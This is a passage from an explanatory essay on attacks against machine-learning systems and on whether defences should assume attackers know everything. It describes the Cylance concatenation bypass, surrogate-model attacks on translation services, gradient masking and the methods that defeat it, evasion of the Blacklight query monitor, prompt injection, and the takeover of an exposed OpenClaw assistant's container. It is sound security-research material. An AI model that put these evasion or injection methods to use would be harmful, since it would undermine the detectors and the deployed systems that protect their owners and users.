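They ended up with one simple modification that made 88.5% of 384 malicious files pass as harmless, without requiring the files to be rewritten. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports that Cylance measured a 50% success rate in its own tests, but notes that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

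Cylance learned of the problem on 18 July 2019, the day it became public, and sent customers an automatic patch three days later. The company added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center doubted that this would stop similar attacks, since attackers could almost certainly manipulate the remaining features too. In September, Skylight reported that the home edition was still vulnerable. Cylance said it had fixed the business edition, but Skylight could not check this.

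Cylance was not unusual in giving its model to customers. A 2021 study found that 41% of mobile apps using machine learning did not protect their models at all.

### Commercial translation services

Google, Bing and Systran kept their translation models on their own servers. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (Wallace, Stern and Song, 2020) describes how the researchers trained surrogate models on the services' translations. For English to German, they submitted about 4.5 million sentences, and they estimate that the data for such a copy could cost as little as $10. On the main test, the surrogates scored within 0.6 BLEU points of the originals. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

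The researchers then used the surrogates' gradients to choose which words to change. One example was a cry for help from someone in a temperature of over 100°F. Changing the number to 102 made Google's translation give the temperature as 22°C. When the researchers tried to turn one word of the translation into its opposite, 12% to 23% of the attacks that worked on a surrogate also worked on the real service.

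Wallace and colleagues also tested how well an attacker could do without queries. They trained a model with a standard published architecture on a public collection of human translations. Attacks developed on this model fooled Google's system 8.8% of the time, about half as often as attacks developed on the surrogate trained with Google's translations.

Their experiments with models they had trained themselves make the same comparison under better control. They measured how similar two models' translations were by scoring one against the other with BLEU:

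| Pair of models | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Same training data, different random seeds | 62.1 |
| Target, and a surrogate trained on its answers with a different architecture and different text | 63.2 |
| Target, and a surrogate trained on its answers with the same architecture and text | 69.7 |

An attacker who could query the target, but had neither its architecture nor its data, could therefore train a model about as close to the target as one made by repeating the target's training with a new seed, although the attacker used three times as much text. But attacks transferred much more often from a surrogate trained on the target's answers (38%) than between two models of the same architecture trained on separate halves of one collection (11.5%). An attacker who trains on a separate half is close to a translucent-box attacker, although Wallace and colleagues call the 11.5% a very rough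 baseline.

Attackers do not always need even a surrogate model. In *Translate your gibberish* (2023), researchers used a gradient-free search method to get wrong or offensive translations from Google, DeepL and Yandex.

### Kaspersky's test of its own detector

*How to confuse antimalware neural networks* describes a similar test on malware by the antivirus company Kaspersky. The company's researchers attacked a network they had built to resemble the product's, not the live product. They trained it on about 300 million files, half of them malicious. With one false alarm per 100,000 harmless files, the network detected about 60% of the malware. An attacker with the weights could disguise about 89% of the files it had caught.

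They then assumed that the network ran on the company's servers, and that a program on the customer's computer extracted each file's features and sent them there. An attacker can learn the features by taking the program apart, and can get labels by scanning files with the product. The researchers collected new files and trained surrogates with different numbers and sizes of layers. Attacks developed on these surrogates worked about as well against the original network as attacks that used its weights, and sometimes better, but they took more steps.

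For this test, the researchers read published papers on attacks, but not on Kaspersky's methods. The ATLAS record on PromptRiskDB, *Confusing Antimalware Neural Networks*, describes a review of earlier attacks on antivirus products, and the gradient method came from the paper by Papernot and colleagues. MITRE treats this kind of reading as a separate technique, called searching open AI vulnerability analysis. The test may also overstate what an outsider could achieve, because the researchers designed their surrogates by varying a network they already knew.

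| Target | From publications | From queries | From the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance | The word "ensemble" | Not needed: ran the model itself | Weights, features and scoring code |
| Translation services | Standard architecture, public text | Millions of translations | Nothing |
| Kaspersky's network | General attack methods | Labels for new files | Features |

MITRE recommends that companies limit the connection between the methods they publish and the models, data and algorithms they use in production. Following that advice would have made little difference in any of these three cases. Cylance would have gained more by keeping its weights off customers' computers, and the translation services by making it harder to collect millions of translations.

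### What criminals do

Criminals attack AI systems. A MITRE (2023) fact sheet on ATLAS cites losses of over $77 million from an attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition system. This is presumably the attack listed as "Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System" in an early ATLAS *Case Studies Page*. The name suggests that the criminals replaced the camera feed with their own, which would require little knowledge of the model.

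In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from Meta and Norton, looked for evidence of more sophisticated methods. They searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then examined three cases in detail.

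Facebook's defence against spam has four layers, whereas researchers usually imagine a single classifier that reads a post and accepts or rejects it. The first layer looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for suspicious patterns of behaviour. Only the fourth examines the content, using the kind of neural network that researchers usually attack. A spammer whose post disappears does not know which layer caught it, and Facebook may respond differently to the same post at different times. The first layer also blocks attackers who send many queries in quick succession. A spammer who had the content classifier's weights would still have to get past the other layers.

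The second case was a commercial detector that uses image classifiers to recognise phishing pages, which imitate a real company's site to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most popular targets. Two researchers reviewed about half of them, stopping once they had found 100 possible adversarial examples. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). These tricks don't require a gradient, and phishers have used similar ones for decades.

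The third was a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. The teams did not know how the detectors worked, but could see the probability each one returned. Four teams evaded every detector with every page:

| Place | Queries | Days until the last submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 42 |
| 3 | 608 | 12 |

Two people from Kaspersky won the contest because its rules rewarded using fewer queries. They had planned to copy the detectors by querying them, but after seeing a rival succeed with only a few hundred queries, they relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that counting queries, as researchers usually do, leaves out the attacker's time and expertise.

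They also surveyed all 88 papers on attacks on machine learning, or defences against them, from the four leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 89% considered only neural networks, 63% used images, and 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% experimented on a real system. The research therefore shows that sophisticated attacks are possible, but mostly in settings where criminals have little reason to use them.

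The resources required may explain why criminals prefer simpler methods. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argues that computing an adversarial example takes fewer resources than building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious signature. If he is right, a published description of the detector would mostly help attackers compute the examples, which was already the less demanding step.

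### Could better attacks be going unnoticed?

The lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because an attack based on published methods leaves few traces. Anyone can read a paper without the company's knowledge. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection of Search Open Technical Databases* (2025) warns that such research may happen out of the target's sight, and advises defenders to look for later stages of the attack instead. Attackers can also test an attack privately on a surrogate model, so the company sees only the finished input.

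Even then, the company may not recognise it. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out that some of the 100 phishing pages came from a gradient-based method, and that they could be sure only by asking the attackers. Even if they could have recognised every such page and had found none, the true share could still be as high as 3%, since a sample of 100 would then contain none about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Their sample also contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A more successful attack would have made the detector classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so no analyst would have reviewed it.

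Many companies were not looking for these attacks either. In a 2020 survey of 28 companies, most did not know how to answer questions about adversarial machine learning.

Many attackers probably use crude methods because simple tricks still work well enough. Poor detection can't fully explain why crude attacks are so common, because fewer phishers would be blurring logos if gradient-based attacks were easy and worked much better. If defenders learned to stop the simple tricks, more sophisticated attacks could become worth the effort. The evidence on criminals therefore shows more about what is profitable now than about what a determined attacker could do with published methods.

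### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Recent additions to ATLAS mostly concern language models and AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 20 new case studies and 45 new techniques from the latest phase of work. MITRE's first practice scenarios for companies involve prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a chatbot instructions that override its owner's.

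In the newest of the eight cases listed under searching technical publications, from January 2026, a researcher used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find hundreds of exposed control panels for ClawdBot, a personal AI assistant later renamed OpenClaw. Some had no password protection. The researcher found keys to other services in the assistant's settings, and on at least one machine got the assistant to run commands with full control of its container, the isolated environment it ran in. The researcher did not rely on papers about the model, and an attacker who exploits an exposed control panel needs neither the model's weights nor any knowledge of its training. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes MITRE's follow-up, which mapped the steps attackers depend on in such incidents.

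In other recent cases, attackers also bypassed the model. Trend Micro, a security company, contributed a case to ATLAS in which the target was the cloud computers that run AI systems. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), from MITRE's broader catalogue of cyberattacks, adds a breach of Mexican government systems in which the attackers used AI as a tool.

Anthropic alleges that three Chinese developers targeted Claude itself in distillation campaigns. But by its account, they relied on queries, not on anything the company had published about how it trained the model.

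## Should defences be tested against attackers who know everything?

Criminals rarely seem to need the weights of the systems they attack, and most AI companies publish too little for anyone to repeat their training. Both facts count against the claim that attackers know a system's internals, but they don't settle whether a company should judge its defences as if they did. Someone could accept that standard while believing that no attacker will ever see the weights. Koh and colleagues took a similar position in their work on poisoning.

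### Kerckhoffs's principle

The standard comes from cryptography. A cipher has a method, such as a machine that scrambles messages, and a key, such as a string of digits that sets the machine up. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy captures the system, so that only the key has to be secret. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later shortened this to "The enemy knows the system being used".

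The rule is practical. An army may have thousands of cipher machines, and an enemy who captures just one learns the method for good, but the army can replace a captured key the same day.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, compare arguments about openness in computer security and in AI. They concede that secrecy helps if designers build the best system they can and then hide how it works, because an attacker has to find that out first. But they object to relying on secrecy, because it gives designers false confidence and keeps away outsiders who might have found and reported flaws. Hiding a flaw also doesn't fix it, and an attacker may still find it independently.

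### What is the key to a model?

Applying the principle to machine learning requires deciding which part of a model is the key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives two tests for anything a defender wants to keep secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract it.

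The weights are the obvious candidate for the secret key, but they are expensive to replace. IBM estimated that the final pretraining run for a small language model cost $2 million, and a frontier model costs far more. Replacing weights also gives less protection than replacing a key. An old key can't decrypt messages encrypted with a new one, but Ge and colleagues found that attacks often carried over between networks trained with different random seeds. A company whose weights leaked could therefore retrain from scratch and still be exposed to many attacks developed on the stolen copy.

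Weights also leak through use. An attacker can calculate all the weights of a logistic regression from its answers, but only small parts of a large language model. An evader may not need exact weights, though. With a good cipher, a key that has a few wrong digits produces gibberish, whereas in the linear example, a surrogate with both weights wrong made the attacker's change only 4% longer.

Training data make an even worse key. Hall and colleagues point out that ordinary software keeps its private data separate from its design, while a model's behaviour depends on the data it learned from. Sharing the weights, or merely answering queries, can expose some of that data, and a hospital can't replace its patients' records after a leak.

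Carlini and colleagues accept random numbers drawn afresh for each query as a legitimate secret, provided that the attacker knows their distribution. They reject a fixed random vector added to every output, which an attacker can recover from one query whose true scores are known. If the true scores are 2.0 and 0.5 and the service returns 2.3 and 0.4, the attacker subtracts to get 0.3 and −0.1, and can then correct every later output.

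MoNet, the defence that encrypts pixels before they reach the network, falls somewhere in between. Its key is random and separate from the weights, but the network was trained on pixels encrypted with that key, so changing the key would presumably mean retraining the network.

### The case for white-box tests

Carlini and colleagues say that nobody should count on keeping a defence's method secret, even when attackers can only send queries. They see no reason to test a defence against an attacker who doesn't know about it, except to show that it fails even against that attacker. They do not claim that attackers usually have the model's weights.

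The argument for also giving the attacker the weights is that a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, since they can ignore the weights and send queries. So if no white-box attack works, no black-box attack works either. But a defence may withstand queries and still fail against someone with the weights.

A tester can try only some of the possible attacks. A network that keeps 60% accuracy under ten attacks might drop to zero under the eleventh, so the tests show only that its true robustness is no higher than 60%. This is why Carlini and colleagues emphasise adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested. Existing attacks were tuned to existing defences, and may fail against a new one because of problems that an attacker could quickly fix.

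White-box tests are also useful when there is no attacker. Suppose a car's vision system fails in one situation in a billion. A million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attack that uses the weights searches for failures directly. If a thorough search finds none, the system is unlikely to fail by accident.

### Gradient masking

A defence can pass a white-box test by spoiling the attacker's gradient while leaving the model's errors in place. Researchers call this gradient masking.

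In the linear example, the weights are (3, −4), the constant is 1, and the input (0, 0) has a score of 1. Suppose the provider rounds each number in the input to the nearest 0.1 before scoring it. A tiny change to either number now has no effect on the score. The gradient is therefore zero, so projected gradient descent never changes the input, and the defence appears to stop the attack completely.

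But the change that fooled the model before, (−0.12, +0.16), still works. It rounds to (−0.1, +0.2), which has a score of 1 − 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.1, so the label flips. Rounding makes the model slightly easier to fool, because the smaller change (−0.06, +0.16) rounds to the same point but would not have flipped the original model's label.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) shows how to attack such a defence. The attacker runs the input through the whole system, including the rounding, to get the score, but computes the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged. This gives (3, −4), the gradient the defence was hiding. The method works on many kinds of preprocessing because a step that cleans up a picture has to leave it looking much the same.

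Other defences mask the gradient with randomness, for example by resizing each picture at random before classifying it, so the gradient differs from one run to the next. Athalye and colleagues average the gradient over many random draws and look for a change to the picture that fools the classifier on most of them. The random numbers drawn for each query are a legitimate secret, but a defence that relies on them can still give little protection.

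Transfer attacks also get around masking, because the attacker computes the gradient on a different model. A black-box attack can therefore beat a white-box attack, which Athalye and colleagues list as a warning sign. It means the white-box attack was badly designed, since anyone with the weights could have run the black-box attack too. It is equally suspicious if one large step beats many small ones, or if an attack sometimes fails when there is no limit on the change, since the attacker could then swap in a different picture.

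### How many defences survived?

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand white-box attackers but came with no mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely, leaving the models with 0% to 9% accuracy under attack, and the seventh partially. Adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, did not mask its gradients and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

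Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Even so, they got past all 13 of the recent defences they selected, and most of these added no robustness. A common mistake in testing defences was to reuse an attack that had been adapted to an earlier one.

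The attacks by Tramèr and colleagues were simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known tools. But no single attack worked on every defence, and they conclude that nobody can automate adaptive testing. They chose each of the 13 defences to illustrate a different idea, so the sample was not random. They also acknowledge that some of these ideas might work in another form. In 2025, researchers who used adaptive attacks on defences for language models reported similar results.

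Breaking a defence can be quick. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) documents an attack that took two and a half hours, from first looking at the code to the final break, and calls this fairly typical.

All of these attackers had the weights and knew the defence. A defence that fails against them might still stop someone with neither the weights nor knowledge of the defence. Critics of worst-case testing think researchers have neglected this possibility. *Beware the Black-Box* tested it on nine defences.

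### Models inside larger systems

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that worst-case tests isolate the model from the system around it. A real company can log queries, block accounts and call in an analyst. In the usual test, it can harden the model once but can't respond to anything the attacker then tries. Researchers have therefore designed defences that fit the test. Eykholt and colleagues examined 31 evasion defences in a widely used software library and found that every one either changes the model or filters its inputs.

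Eykholt and colleagues give the example of a published attack on a hospital system that detects improper access to patients' records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who has the detector's weights and knows some or all of the week's record requests, about 82,000 on average. When the attacker knew 30% of the requests, the attack still hid the forbidden access 70% of the time. But 30% is nearly 25,000 requests, and they estimate that a doctor who worked every day would make about 140, not counting colleagues' requests that the doctor happened to see. An employee with access to the detector and all the logs would probably work in the IT department, and could bypass the detector altogether.

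White-box access is often a sign of a bigger security problem. In one incident, a misconfigured server exposed the source code and security credentials of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company. An attacker could have used them to get the model, but making the model more robust would not have been the obvious remedy.

Eykholt and colleagues also tested how easily an attack in progress can be detected. They ran two attacks 100 times each on a CIFAR-10 network hardened by adversarial training, and both succeeded every time. They then added Blacklight, the defence that detects similar queries, and had it store the last 50 queries. Projected gradient descent then succeeded before detection in 7 runs, and Square Attack in 13. Blacklight raised no false alarms on about 132,000 ordinary pictures and voice recordings.

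These results favour the defender in two ways. First, an attacker who had the weights would run projected gradient descent on their own computer and send only the finished picture, so there would be nothing to detect. Second, the attackers did not adapt to the defence. When attackers did adapt, by sending 35 rounds of harmless pictures between attack rounds, projected gradient descent succeeded 25 times out of 100, and Eykholt and colleagues report that longer gaps brought success close to 100%. They argue that the extra queries require more time and money, and that an attacker who underestimates the length of the memory will set off an alarm. They also acknowledge that someone could train a surrogate with harmless queries and attack that instead.

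Their argument is more convincing for systems whose outputs outsiders can't see. The hospital's detector has no public interface, and neither does a company's network monitor. A hacker might learn only that some malware has stopped reporting back, and would have to guess why.

### Is a robust model worth buying?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris put the objection in terms of money in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025). Making a model robust usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs, which costs the company money whether or not anyone attacks.

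Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model does no worse on attacks than on anything else. The two error rates are then

ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + pA

robust model: 1 − A + z

If all errors are equally bad, the robust model is better only when z is less than pA. If accuracy is 95% and 1% of inputs are attacks, pA is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model has to be more than 94.05% accurate.

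Few robust models come that close. In the ImageNet experiments by Fenaux and colleagues, the undefended models were 75.8% accurate on ordinary pictures, and the defended ones were 4.1 points less accurate. By this formula, attacked pictures would have to make up more than 5.4% of the total before the defended models classified more pictures correctly overall. The actual threshold would be higher, because attacks also succeed against defended models.

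Some errors do more harm than others, however. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan approved by mistake. An honest borrower may pay it back, while a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. If one ImageNet picture in 1,000 were an attack, the same equation, adjusted for unequal harm, would justify the defended model only if a successful attack did about 57 times as much harm as an ordinary error. That ratio is implausible for a photo album but quite possible for a bank.

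A company can estimate p by checking a random sample of its model's predictions by hand, which Raff and colleagues recommend anyway. If the checkers find no attacks in 300 predictions, p is probably below 1%, assuming they would recognise an attack.

Raff and colleagues rate white-box evasion as impractical against the average company, because an attacker with that much access has easier ways to do harm. They rate grey-box and black-box evasion as realistic, although they cite a study in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers who had the weights. They rate poisoning as unrealistic or impractical however much the attacker knows. These ratings are their own judgement, and the poisoning rating looks too optimistic for models trained on web pages, since an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of a large public dataset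 for $60.

They do recommend robust models for products that customers can take apart, such as Cylance's, and for companies that have already had a model stolen. They also single out governments, banks and firms that supply models to other businesses, because their attackers have either large resources or a lot to gain. They expect this list to grow because, as companies fix other weaknesses, attacking the model may become the easiest option left.

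### Replies to the critics

Some of this criticism targets a stricter rule than advocates of white-box testing proposed. Carlini and colleagues say that a defence meant for security should assume a realistic attacker, and that a spam filter whose weights attackers cannot access should be evaluated differently from a car's vision system. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense* said in 2020 that a published defence need not be perfect, as long as breaking it takes a new idea. If reviewers demand near-perfection, as Eykholt and colleagues complain, they go beyond this advice.

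Defences that rely on parts of the system outside the model also need adaptive tests. The provider can keep the length of Blacklight's memory secret and change it in seconds, but an attacker can learn about it by watching which queries the provider rejects. Feng and colleagues relied on such rejections to beat Blacklight. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, testers should evaluate the monitoring and the model together, against an attacker who knows how both work.

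The argument about money concerns what a company should build, and testing a model doesn't commit the company to building anything. The company already has the weights, so a white-box attack on its own model is cheap to run, and the result replaces Raff and colleagues' assumption that every attack succeeds. A company that learns its model is easy to fool can still decide that attacks are too rare to justify building a different model.

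A company may have little choice but to release models that fail white-box tests, because otherwise it would release very few. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that only two kinds of defence, adversarial training and certified defences, have held up under adaptive testing. Adversarial training is hard to scale to large models and does not protect against kinds of change it was not trained on. Certified defences come with a proof that no change below a certain size will work, but that size is typically smaller than a change people could notice.

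This weakens one of the arguments for openness. Security researchers usually tell the owner about a flaw and wait to publish it until the owner has had time to fix it, but the delay helps less if nobody knows how to fix it. Hall and colleagues raise a different problem, which they think has no good parallel in computer security. If a bank reveals exactly what its model rewards, applicants will adjust their behaviour, and the model will become less useful even if nobody breaks in. Yet outsiders who can't see what the model rewards will struggle to check it for bias. A bank might reasonably keep such details private, but it should still find out how the model performs once applicants have guessed them.

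The table lists suggested attackers to test defences against under different conditions. All of them should know how the defences work, since that is the information a company is least able to keep secret or replace.

| Deployment | Attackers worth testing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights published, or installed on customers' devices | Evader with the weights | Anyone can copy the model and attack it in private |
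| Private model fine-tuned from a public one | Evader who uses the public model as a surrogate | The two models may have similar gradients |
| Public service that answers queries | Evader with several accounts, who sends queries and trains surrogates on the answers | Monitoring slows this attacker down but may not stop them |
| Internal detector that gives outsiders no answers | Evader with similar data and only a few attempts, and an employee with partial access | Feedback is slow and indirect |
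| Bank, government or supplier of models to other firms | Evader with stolen weights, as well as those without | Attackers have the means or the motive to steal the model |
| Model trained on web pages or users' data | Poisoner who knows the data sources and the training process | The weights do not exist yet when the attack begins |
| Safety-critical system with no likely attacker | Automated search that uses the weights | Random tests miss rare failures |
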